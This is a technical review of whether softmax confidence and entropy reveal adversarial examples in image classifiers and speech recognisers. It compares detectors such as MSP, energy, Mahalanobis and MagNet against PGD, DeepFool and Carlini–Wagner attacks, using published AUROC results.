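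To test whether an adversarial example's confidence reflects its strength, Ozbulak and colleagues measured the transfer rate, which is how often examples made on one network also fool another. On each of three ImageNet networks, they made 2,500 examples optimised towards one class and 2,500 optimised towards two, and followed them for 500 steps. With one class, confidence jumped to almost 100% within a few steps, but the transfer rate kept rising after that. With two classes, confidence stayed near 60% while the transfer rate rose.

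The final transfer rate had to be 100%, because examples that had not transferred by the last step were discarded. The perturbation could also grow during the attack, which may explain the rise in transfer better than the logits do. Even so, confidence barely changed while the examples became more effective against other networks.

Besides transfer, strength can mean how stable a mistake is. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) studies this stability using an entropy computed from the classifier's confidence as a mask slides over the image. Four of the nine attacks, including PGD, gave distributions close to those of clean images, which the paper interprets as greater stability. This measurement requires many predictions per image and cannot be recovered from the entropy of the original output.

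### Thresholding the logits

If over-optimised examples have logits that no genuine image reaches, a detector can look for those logits directly. The same three researchers tried this in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. For each class, they took the top logits of the correctly classified training images and set the threshold

T = Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. The detector flags an image if its top logit exceeds the threshold for the predicted class. With k = 3, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images across five combinations of dataset and network. For the main experiment, they chose the smallest k that flagged none of the training or test images, which ranged from 2.2 to 4.9.

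They then generated 500 adversarial examples per class, using an iterative version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and recorded the highest logit reached, z_max. They measured coverage as (z_max − T) / z_max, averaged over classes. Coverage was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on three ImageNet networks.

These figures are shares of the logit range, although the paper presents them as approximate shares of adversarial examples detected. If the threshold is 50 and the most extreme example reaches 250, coverage is 80%, even when the other 499 examples stay below 50 and escape detection. The detection rate depends on how many examples exceed the threshold.

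The paper acknowledges that an attacker can evade the detector by capping the logit, and proposes it as a first filter that takes little compute. The filter uses the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. It is probably less effective against attacks on many classes at once, because average top logits fell quickly in the 2018 experiments when the attack targeted several classes.

### A margin is not a distance

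Even an exact logit margin does not show how far an image is from the decision boundary. That also depends on the local slope, which is how quickly the gap between the two leading logits changes as the image changes. If the network is roughly linear between the image and the boundary, then

distance ≈ t / ‖∇_x(z_a − z_b)‖₂

where t is the margin between the leading class a and the runner-up b. Suppose one adversarial example has a margin of 4 and a slope of 8 per unit of L2 distance, while another has a margin of 1 and a slope of 1. With two classes, their entropies are 0.09 and 0.58. The usual reading would place the second example closer to the boundary, but it is about 1 unit away and the first is only 0.5.

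Some researchers still use confidence as a substitute for distance from the decision boundary. For instance, *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) sorts inputs into five bins by confidence and treats the higher bins as further from the boundary. Whether this works depends on the network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if logit margin and distance rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a threshold on the margin can perfectly separate images within any chosen distance of the boundary from those further away only if the network is margin-consistent.

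They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimating each clean image's L∞ distance with a minimal-perturbation attack. They compared the rankings of images by margin and by distance using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 for 30 of the networks. Ignoring ties, margin and distance put 64% to 93% of image pairs in the same order, depending on the network. Robust accuracy did not predict which networks would have a high τ.

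This is fairly good evidence for the usual reading on clean images and adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues left specially crafted inputs to future work, but noted that the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had small margins. Small margins are expected there, because the attack that produced those examples seeks the nearest boundary. The result doesn't establish the same relationship for PGD examples or for networks without adversarial training.

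If the logit gap can change by at most L per unit of distance, an example with margin t is at least t / L from the boundary. Even a small margin doesn't put an upper limit on this distance, because the actual slope may be much less than L. Computing the smallest valid L for a deep network is generally intractable, and a loose upper bound may make the guaranteed distance too small to be useful.

### Temperature changes entropy without changing predictions

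Dividing every logit by a positive number T, called the temperature, changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. For a two-class output with a margin of 4 and an entropy of 0.09, a temperature of 4 reduces the margin to 1 and raises the entropy to 0.58, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles the margin to 8 and lowers the entropy to 0.003. The input's distance from the boundary stays the same, because both the margin and its slope are divided by T.

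Developers often fit the softmax temperature T on validation data to make confidence match accuracy more closely. This can change the mean entropy of a set of adversarial examples, even though the network still makes the same mistakes on them.

With three or more classes, temperature can also change which of two inputs has the higher entropy. An output split evenly between two classes, with no probability elsewhere, has an entropy of 0.69 at both T = 1 and T = 0.25. A ten-class output in which one class leads nine tied classes by 2.2 logits has an entropy of 1.79 at T = 1 but 0.01 at T = 0.25. The AUROC of an entropy detector can therefore depend on T, but temperature never changes how the logit margin ranks inputs.

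### Can softmax entropy express a lack of knowledge?

Some researchers read high entropy as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the network lacks relevant knowledge. Others deny that a single softmax output can express epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues collect several such criticisms, including Gal and Ghahramani's remark that the softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence".

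Hein and colleagues proved that, for networks built from rectified linear units, multiplying an input by a large enough number, which moves it far from the training data, can produce arbitrarily high confidence. Pearce and colleagues cite this proof but argue that it matters most in toy problems with unbounded inputs. Image pixels have a fixed range, so an unfamiliar photograph is not simply a training image multiplied by a large number.

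*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single network can have lower entropy on an unfamiliar image than on an ambiguous one. Suppose two networks give an unfamiliar image the probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both give an ambiguous image (0.5, 0.5). The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 for both images, but each network alone has zero entropy on the unfamiliar image and 0.69 on the ambiguous one. The paper's general result is that if the averaged predictions for two inputs have similar entropy and the networks disagree sufficiently more on one input, at least some of the networks must have lower entropy on that input.

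Pearce and colleagues accept that entropies vary more between networks on unfamiliar inputs, but expect the average entropy of the individual networks to rise too. The two claims are compatible because the result compares only inputs with similar averaged entropy. The disagreement is partly about which data to test. Mukhoti and colleagues added many ambiguous digits to the training set, so familiar images had high entropy too. Pearce and colleagues reply that most benchmarks contain little ambiguity, and that softmax still separated these digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 84%.

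Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy detected the unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 92.6% for a density estimate of the final-layer features. Pearce and colleagues attribute this 4.2-point gap to ambiguous training data and to unfamiliar images landing in confident regions of the softmax. They attribute the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of training images. No score based only on those features could separate images that share them, so replacing softmax would not solve this larger problem.

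This supports the view that entropy captures some epistemic uncertainty, but it also supports Mukhoti and colleagues' point that density captures more. The software library *probly* (2026) follows them in its version of the method, using softmax entropy to represent ambiguity and feature density to represent a lack of knowledge. The two kinds of score do overlap. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.39 between entropy and a simple measure of distance from the class centres.

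Pearce and colleagues' experiments exclude adversarial examples, but Mukhoti and colleagues' results on ImageNet-O suggest that entropy may be a fragile signal under attack. ImageNet-O contains natural images from unfamiliar classes, selected because a ResNet-50 was confident about them. With a ResNet-50, entropy reached an AUROC of 50.65%, little better than chance, and feature density reached 59.44%. If selecting confident images can remove the signal, an attack that optimises for confidence should be able to remove it too.

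### Reporting the mean entropy of adversarial examples

A mean entropy of 0.05 supports the claim that an attack made the network concentrate its probability on one class for most examples. Since entropy cannot be negative, at most a tenth of the examples can have an entropy above 0.5. A mean of 0.69 is less informative, because the network might split its probability evenly between two classes on every example, or half the examples might have an entropy of 0.01 and the other half 1.37. A histogram would distinguish these cases. The average should include only images that fooled the network, because otherwise it mixes the entropy of mistakes with that of correct predictions.

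A comparison between attacks is easiest to interpret if they fool the same network on the same images at the same temperature. Comparing networks also requires the entropy of clean images, and preferably a temperature fitted to each network on clean validation data. For example, the high mean entropy of Zou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning network under attack could partly reflect smaller logits on all images, which its entropy on clean images would help to check.

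Mean entropy alone doesn't show that one set of adversarial examples is closer to the decision boundary or weaker than another. Researchers can estimate distance by running a minimal-perturbation attack from each example and recording how far the image moves before the predicted class changes, and whether the new class is the correct one. They can compare strength by measuring how often each set fools a second network, with the same perturbation budget for every attack.

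## Does an entropy threshold separate adversarial from clean inputs?

The idea of flagging high-entropy inputs comes from research on ordinary mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* showed that the MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions much better than chance. Kalita and Singh note that it has remained a strong baseline, and their results support this. On clean test images, the MSP of their fourteen CIFAR-10 networks separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.920. In another of their analyses, only 15 of about 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong.

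A threshold that catches ordinary errors can miss adversarial examples. High confidence is a sign of correctness only because confident errors are rare among inputs that nobody chose to fool the network, and an attacker can search for them. Natural damage to the images weakens the signal without reversing it. On a standard set of 19 corruptions, which includes noise and blur, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.835 with the MSP and 0.837 with entropy. When Kalita and Singh mixed clean images with images attacked by PGD at 2/255, the AUROC of the MSP fell to 0.32, which means the networks were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

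### PGD against fourteen CIFAR-10 networks

Kalita and Singh then tested whether the same scores could separate attacked images from clean ones. They ran ten steps of L∞ PGD on 500 test images per run, from a random start within the budget and with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The attack used each network's gradients but no information about the detectors. They tested fourteen convolutional networks, all released by other people, with three random seeds each, for a total of 42 runs. The seeds changed only the choice of images and the random noise, so the evidence still comes from only fourteen networks.

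They compared the MSP with several other scores:

- The energy score, ln Σ_k exp(z_k), roughly follows the top logit. Low values count as suspicious.
- The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's final-layer features lie from the class averages, relative to the spread of the training features.
- Label stability is the share of six mild changes to the image that leave the predicted class the same. The changes are a rotation of 2°, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression.
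- The consistency score averages label stability with a measure of how little the confidence moves under those changes.
- Embedding drift measures how far the final-layer features move under the same changes.

The table gives the AUROC for each score. The last two rows use clean images from other datasets instead of attacked ones.

| Images to detect | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Label stability | Consistency, all six changes | Consistency, noise only | Embedding drift |
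|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.761 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.914 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.936 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.888 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.684 | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.811 |

On the same networks, low confidence is useful for detecting unfamiliar photographs but misleading for detecting PGD attacks. The energy score fails in almost exactly the same way as the MSP even though it keeps the absolute size of the logits, so the failure can't come from softmax discarding information about scale. PGD raises the top logit itself above its usual level for clean images.

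Kalita and Singh did not test entropy here, but it would almost certainly have failed too, because it ranks very confident predictions in nearly the same order as the MSP does.

The scores that do work use information beyond the output probabilities. Kalita and Singh predicted before running the test that consistency would beat the MSP and the logit margin, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. But its advantage over chance shrinks as the budget grows, probably because an image far inside the wrong class region keeps its wrong label under mild changes. The effect is clearest in the noise-only version, where the attacked images at 8/255 were more stable under faint noise than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis score instead improves with the budget, perhaps because a larger perturbation pushes the features further from those of any training class. Embedding drift was the best score at every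 budget, but it was one of the weaker scores for unfamiliar photographs.

### Why a larger budget makes the score worse

A simple model explains the trend. Take two classes, and suppose the network classifies a clean image correctly with a logit margin of m. The attack moves the logit gap by g in favour of the wrong class, so the margin after the attack is |m − g|. The attacked image is less confident than the clean one if

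|m − g| < m, which means 0 < g < 2m

Confidence is lowest at g = m, where the two classes tie. At g = 2m, the network is as confident in the wrong class as it originally was in the right one, and beyond that it is more confident. A low-confidence detector therefore depends on the attack stopping before g reaches 2m.

Suppose every clean image has a margin of 6 logits and PGD shifts the gap toward the wrong class by 4 logits for each 1/255 of budget. At 1/255 the prediction is still correct, with a margin of 2. At 2/255 it is wrong with a margin of 2, and at 4/255 it is wrong with a margin of 10. The detector's AUROC would be 1 at the two smaller budgets and 0 at 4/255. At 3/255 it would be 0.5, because the wrong prediction would have the same margin of 6 as the clean images. Real images have different margins and respond differently to the attack, so the AUROC declines gradually.

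At 2/255, the AUROC was 0.370, so the attacked image was already the more confident one in about 63% of random pairs of an attacked and a clean image. Most images had probably passed the turning point at that budget. The AUROC should rise above 0.5 at a smaller budget, but 2/255 was the smallest Kalita and Singh tried.

Some attacks may also have failed at 2/255. An image that PGD pushes towards the boundary but not across it keeps its correct label and loses confidence, so flagging it counts as a detection even though the attack failed. Failures can't have affected the results much at the larger budgets, because a similar PGD attack with 20 steps changed 98% of predictions at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255 on four of the networks.

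### Four attacks on the same networks

If the model above is roughly right, the AUROC should depend on the attack as well as the budget. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) directly compares four attacks against sixteen detectors designed to flag unfamiliar inputs to an already trained classifier. PGD and FGSM had an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool searched for a small L2 perturbation. Masked PGD could change the pixels in one small region without limit, which produces visible damage.

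The table gives the AUROC of the MSP, with the share of attacks that succeeded in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.436 (99.9%) | 0.270 (100%) | 0.041 (99.97%) |
| Masked PGD | 0.747 (68.1%) | 0.662 (88.1%) | 0.222 (98.5%) |
| FGSM | 0.811 (59.2%) | 0.851 (92.0%) | 0.705 (93.3%) |
| DeepFool | 0.869 (100%) | 0.659 (100%) | 0.608 (100%) |

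On ImageNet, maximum softmax probability (MSP) did far worse than chance at detecting PGD examples and clearly better than chance at detecting FGSM examples, even though both attacks had the same budget and norm. Whether an attack raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on how effectively it uses its budget, not only on the budget's size.

On CIFAR-10, the figure for FGSM is hard to interpret because four in ten attacks failed, and failed attacks can lower confidence without causing an error. But on CIFAR-100, FGSM succeeded 92% of the time and the MSP still reached 0.851, so most successful attacks must have left the network less confident than it usually was on clean images.

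GEN, another of the detectors, applies a generalised form of entropy to the softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.418 against PGD and 0.860 against DeepFool, close to the MSP's in both cases. On ImageNet its AUROC against PGD was 0.002. Mahalanobis distance had the opposite weakness there, with an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD but only 0.492 against DeepFool.

For PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues report an MSP AUROC of 0.436, while Kalita and Singh report 0.023. Softmax saturation explains little of this gap. Images whose confidence rounds to exactly 1 tie with one another, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5, but the energy score doesn't saturate and its AUROC in Lorenz and colleagues' study was still 0.396. Differences in the networks and PGD settings are more likely causes. An attack can succeed on almost every image, as Lorenz and colleagues' did, and still produce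 modest margins if its steps are small or few. Experiments with nominally the same attack, dataset and budget can therefore differ widely in how badly a confidence threshold fails.

### Speech recognition, where entropy rose under PGD

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that PGD raised a speech recogniser's entropy so much that entropy alone detected nearly every attack.

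The system recognises sequences of spoken digits. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, processes the audio one time step at a time and gives probabilities for 95 states that make up the digits. A decoder then finds the most plausible sequence of states over the whole recording and converts that sequence to text. The training data contained about 8,000 recordings.

For each attack, Däubener and colleagues drew a random sequence of one to five digits for the system to wrongly recognise. They used an alignment program to find the state each time step needed for that text, then used PGD to change the audio to produce those states, with a limit ε on the perturbation. They computed the entropy at every time step and took the largest value as the recording's score.

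The detector was a normal distribution fitted to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings. It flagged any recording whose score was improbable under that distribution, whether too low or too high. Its AUROC therefore doesn't show whether attacks raised or lowered the scores, but the study reports that all the networks clearly tended to be more uncertain under attack.

| Network | Entropy AUROC, ε = 0.02 | Entropy AUROC, ε = 0.05 |
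|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.991 | 0.978 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.998 | 0.988 |

The last three networks average several predictions for each input, either from separately trained networks or from random variations of one. Averaging made little difference to how well entropy detected adversarial inputs. Mutual information, which only these networks can provide, was better than entropy in one case, the ensemble at ε = 0.05 (0.993 versus 0.990). With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information was no better than chance.

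For every network, the AUROC was slightly lower at the larger budget. It also fell as the budget grew in the image experiments, but here it started near 1 and hardly changed.

### What could explain the opposite result

When a recording is scored by its maximum entropy over time, one high-entropy time step is enough to make the whole recording look uncertain. Suppose a recording has 200 time steps and each has a 2% chance of high entropy under attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one high-entropy step is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If the chance per step were 0.02% on clean audio, only about 4% of clean recordings would have one. The maximum can therefore separate the two groups well even if the network is confident at nearly every attacked step. Real time steps aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

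*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested seven modern speech recognisers in four languages and compared many ways of summarising the output probabilities. Its main score took the median of the probabilities at each time step and averaged it over the recording. Against targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which force the system to output a chosen text, this score had an average AUROC of 0.989. Mean entropy worked about as well. Unlike a maximum, an average isn't decided by one uncertain time step, so the difference between clean and attacked audio probably extends beyond a single step in most cases.

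The task is also harder for the attacker. In an image attack, the whole perturbation serves one decision, but in the digit recogniser it has to target a particular state at every time step. The input features at one step also depend on the neighbouring steps, so a change that helps one step may hurt the next. The decoder searches for a plausible sequence, so it can output the attacker's text even when many of the individual decisions are near a boundary. This explanation is an inference from how the system works, and Däubener and colleagues did not test it.

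Many of the attacks were also only partly successful. The recognised text came closer to the attacker's text as ε rose to about 0.04, but no further, so the attacks in the detection test at ε = 0.02 had not reached their full effect. Even at ε = 0.05 and above, accuracy with respect to the attacker's text was only 0.4 to 0.7 for the three networks that average predictions. The ordinary network was considerably easier to attack, yet its entropy was just as good a detector at both budgets, so partial success can't fully explain the detection results.

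The stopping rule may matter more in the later study. The Carlini–Wagner attack on speech reduces the perturbation step by step once it has produced the desired text. Like its image version with κ = 0, it does not reward making the prediction more confident than necessary. PGD has no such rule, and when Pizarro and colleagues used it without a target text, the average AUROC of the median score dropped to 0.866. The perturbations in that test were roughly 24 to 27 decibels quieter than the speech. The drop is consistent with attacks that stop early being easier to detect, but the two attacks also differed in their goal and the loudness of the perturbation.

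The AUROC of 0.866 may also overstate how well the detector works. Pizarro and colleagues looked for thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, but accepted a higher rate when needed to catch at least half of the attacks. The resulting false positive rate averaged 49% across PGD and two other untargeted attacks, and was about 1% for targeted attacks.

One could test these explanations by measuring entropy separately at the time steps where the attacker's state won and at those where it did not. If successful steps have low entropy, speech recognisers behave like image classifiers at each step, and the high score comes from the steps where the attack failed. If successful steps also have high entropy, the difference comes from the network or the attack.

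*AEGIS* also reports higher entropy for attacked images, but it measures the entropy of a second network, not of the classifier under attack. This second network sorts images into six categories, one for clean images and five for types of attack. Its entropy averages 0.23 for clean images, 1.12 for FGSM and 1.45 for PGD. This entropy measures how unsure the second network is about an image's category, and can be high even when the classifier under attack is certain of a wrong answer.

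### When the sign changes

In the two-class model, low confidence is a sign of an attack only if the attack shifts the logit gap by less than 2m, where m is the clean margin. Detection therefore depends on the clean margin as well as the strength of the attack. If a network is very confident on clean images, an attack has to shift the gap further before its misclassifications are as confident as the clean predictions.

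The results for DeepFool fit this account. DeepFool stops when the top two classes are nearly tied, so its AUROC depends mainly on how often clean images are also near a tie. Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95.3% accurate, and the MSP's AUROC against DeepFool was 0.869. Their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks were 77.2% and 76.2% accurate, with AUROCs of 0.659 and 0.608. Less accurate networks usually make less confident predictions, and a low-confidence clean image is hard to tell from a low-confidence adversarial one. The AUROCs for PGD fall in the same order, from 0.436 on CIFAR-10 to 0.041 on ImageNet. But the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so confidence on clean images is probably not the only cause.

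When a system produces many outputs per input, an entropy detector applies its threshold to a summary of their entropies, such as the maximum. The maximum can stay high even when most outputs are confident, because the attack may win some decisions narrowly or not at all. An attacker doesn't face this problem with an image classifier that has a single output.

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't safely choose whether to flag low-confidence or high-confidence inputs. For a fixed set of clean images, the AUROC against a mixture of attacks is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each attack is. With the ImageNet figures for PGD and DeepFool, a detector that flags low-confidence inputs does worse than chance once PGD makes up more than about 19% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, where PGD raised confidence less, the figure is about 85%. Flagging high-confidence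 inputs instead would help against PGD, but the AUROC against DeepFool would then be 0.392 on ImageNet and 0.131 on CIFAR-10.

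## Are low-confidence adversarial examples easier to detect?

A detector that flags low confidence catches low-confidence adversarial examples more easily than high-confidence ones, but how easily depends on the classifier's confidence on clean images. Other detectors measure something else, such as how a prediction changes under noise. Raising κ, the logit margin that the Carlini–Wagner attack targets, makes some of these detectors catch more adversarial examples and others catch fewer.

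### Where the clean images lie

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) considers attacks that stop once the wrong class has a probability of about 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that these images are often easy to tell from clean ones, because on many tasks the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of clean images tends to be above 50%. They give no detection rate for this case, and the argument depends on how far above 50% the MSPs of clean images are.

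Suppose a designer accepts a false positive rate of 5%, and 5% of clean images have a confidence below 0.70. With 0.70 as the cut-off, the detector flags an adversarial example with a confidence of 0.5 and passes one with a confidence of 0.9. On a harder task, the 5% cut-off might be 0.45, and the same two examples would both pass.

An attacker needs little extra margin to get past the cut-off of 0.70. With two classes, a κ of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 is enough. With ten classes, the worst case for the attacker is a nine-way tie for second place, which raises the required κ to ln 21 ≈ 3.0. Researchers usually vary κ in steps of 5 or 10, so even their first step above zero would get past the cut-off.

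The rarity of attacks also limits how useful a threshold can be. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the false positive rate is 5%, at most about 2% of alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the share of alarms that are correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Only one clean image in 1,000 could then have a confidence below the cut-off. For many classifiers this cut-off is probably less than 0.5, in which case an adversarial example near a two-way tie would go undetected. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on low-confidence examples and still miss them at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

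False alarms matter less when a person reviews the flagged images. The classifier is most likely to get clean images wrong when its confidence in them is lowest, so reviewing them is useful even without an attack.

### Forcing a typical entropy

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested how much an attacker has to give up to make the softmax output look normal. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the KL divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution for correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. This divergence equals ln 10 − H, where H is the softmax entropy, so keeping the divergence near its mean also keeps the entropy near its mean.

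Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack changed each image in steps of 1/255, with a small penalty on the L2 size of the change. It had 1,000 steps to produce a wrong prediction whose KL divergence was within r of μ. They kept the divergence in that range with logarithmic barriers, terms such as −ln(μ + r − KL) that grow without bound as the divergence approaches either end of the range.

| Permitted distance r from the mean | L2 change | L∞ change | Attacks that succeeded |
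|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| σ | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| σ/2 | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| σ/4 | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Every limit lowered the attack's success rate and increased the L2 size of the perturbation by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6. But as the limit tightened, both the perturbation size and the success rate fell from σ to σ/2, then rose from σ/2 to σ/4. If the averages include only successful attacks, each row covers a different set of images, and the images that needed the largest perturbations may have dropped out at σ/2.

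The barriers may also have made the task harder than necessary. An image that moves gradually from the right class to a wrong one passes through a tie, where the entropy is at least 0.69 and the divergence at most 1.61. If the network is confident on most clean images, the permitted band may lie entirely above 1.61, and the attack would then have to jump over the tie in a single step. An attack that first crosses the boundary and then adjusts the entropy would avoid this problem, but Hendrycks and Gimpel tried only one attack.

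Other experiments suggest that much smaller perturbations can produce confident mistakes. Kalita and Singh's PGD attack at 8/255 made networks more confident than they were on clean images, and it changed no colour value by more than 0.031. The constrained attack here made L∞ changes that averaged at least 0.101. The networks and the attacks' aims differ, but the comparison makes it doubtful that normal-looking entropy generally requires a large perturbation. An attacker can aim for typical confidence directly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves accept that this can defeat a softmax detector.

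For comparison, the same paper describes a detector that ignores the softmax output. It rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, called principal components, and rescales each pattern's coefficient by how much it normally varies. It then measures the variance of the coefficients for the patterns that contribute least to clean images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.00 for FGSM images and 0.928 for iteratively produced ones, although the attack kept only images with a probability above 50% on the target class.

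When Hendrycks and Gimpel required this variance to stay within one standard deviation of its clean mean, the attack failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. The corresponding limit on the softmax divergence made it fail on only 17%. At least for this attack, matching the typical entropy of clean images was much easier than matching their typical statistics.

### Flagging inputs that are too confident

The reversed MSP rule, which flags unusually high confidence, has an AUROC of 0.977 against Kalita and Singh's PGD attacks at 8/255. The AUROC falls to 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.630 at 2/255, so the rule works well only once the attack has pushed most images far past the decision boundary.

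The figure of 0.977 guarantees less than it seems to. Let d be the detection rate at a false positive rate of 5%. The curve of detection rate against false positive rate is at most d to the left of 5% and at most 1 to the right, so

AUROC ≤ 0.05 d + 0.95

An AUROC of 0.977 therefore implies that d is at least 0.54. d may be much higher, but the AUROC alone isn't enough to show that. At 4/255 the AUROC is below 0.95, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound on d.

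The reversed test also needs more numerical precision than the ordinary one, because its cut-off lies among the most confident clean predictions, where many probabilities may round to exactly 1. Using the logit margin instead avoids these ties.

A defender who wants to catch both low-confidence and high-confidence attacks can split the false alarms between the two ends of the scale. Suppose 2.5% of clean images have a margin below 0.4 and another 2.5% have one above 18. A two-sided test with these cut-offs flags a DeepFool example with a margin of 0.1 and a PGD example with a margin of 25, but misses an adversarial example with a margin of 8. The speech detector of Däubener and colleagues was also two-sided, but the attacks in their experiments mostly raised entropy.

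Each cut-off in a two-sided test has to be stricter than the cut-off in a one-sided test with the same total false positive rate. The two-sided test therefore catches fewer examples of the more common kind of attack, but it also catches some of the other kind.

### Reconstruction error: harder to detect at low κ

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) builds a defence around an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input. Meng and Chen trained it only on clean images, so it should copy clean images well and adversarial ones badly. One type of detector compares an image x with its copy, AE(x), and flags x if the reconstruction error, ‖x − AE(x)‖, is above a threshold. If no detector flags the image, the classifier labels the copy instead of the original. Meng and Chen call this stage the reformer, because copying can remove a small perturbation.

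The MagNet paper ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, nearly all attacks succeeded. With it, more than 99% of the MNIST examples and more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 examples were either flagged by a detector or correctly classified after MagNet reconstructed them, at every κ tested. These percentages are not detection rates, because they include examples that no detector flagged.

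On CIFAR-10, the detector caught more adversarial examples as κ increased, but the reformer corrected fewer. A small κ needs only a small perturbation, which leaves the image close to the clean data. The autoencoder copies such an image with little error, so the detector tends to miss it, but the classifier often labels the copy correctly. A larger κ requires a larger perturbation, which increases the reconstruction error and makes the classifier less likely to label the copy correctly. The combined score dips at intermediate κ, where the reformer has started to fail and the detector is not yet effective.

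For MagNet's detector, then, low-confidence examples are harder to find. The defence copes with them mainly by repairing them.

For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Softmax saturation is a problem for these detectors. Suppose that, with two classes, the wrong class leads by 30 logits on x and by 10 on AE(x). Both outputs put almost all the probability on the wrong class, so the divergence is only about 0.00002. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 reduces the leads to 3 and 1 and raises the divergence to about 0.05.

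Meng and Chen found that a low temperature worked better for examples with a low κ and a high temperature for those with a high κ. They used temperatures of 10 and 40 together. Even a detector that uses probabilities can therefore work on confident examples if it rescales the logits and then compares two outputs.

### A second test of MagNet

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own version of MagNet and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. They raised κ in steps of 5, up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the classifier but not that MagNet was protecting it.

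Lu and colleagues confirmed that the detector rejects more adversarial examples as κ, the attack's confidence parameter, rises. On MNIST, the combined defence was weakest at a κ between 10 and 20, where Meng and Chen had seen no dip. The Carlini–Wagner attack got past the defence at most 10% of the time on MNIST (at κ = 15) and 52% of the time on CIFAR-10 (at κ = 20). The defence did much worse on CIFAR-10 than Meng and Chen had reported, and Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result even with the published training settings.

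Lu and colleagues also tried the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the L1 size of the perturbation to the Carlini–Wagner objective. At each step, it restores the original value of any pixel whose change is below a set amount and shrinks the other changes. On MNIST, with κ = 15, up to 90.2% of these examples got past the defence, compared with 10% for Carlini–Wagner. Both attacks used the same target margin, so the difference can't be due to confidence. They attribute it to the L1 penalty, which removes changes to unimportant pixels.

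The results support the idea that the defense is weakest at intermediate values of κ. Lu and colleagues tested the elastic-net attack with four strengths of the L1 penalty and two rules for choosing the final image. On both datasets, all eight versions succeeded most often at a κ of 15 or 20, as did Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, adding detectors based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence raised the combined score against Carlini–Wagner to more than 96% at every κ, but the best elastic-net version still succeeded 55.6% of the time.

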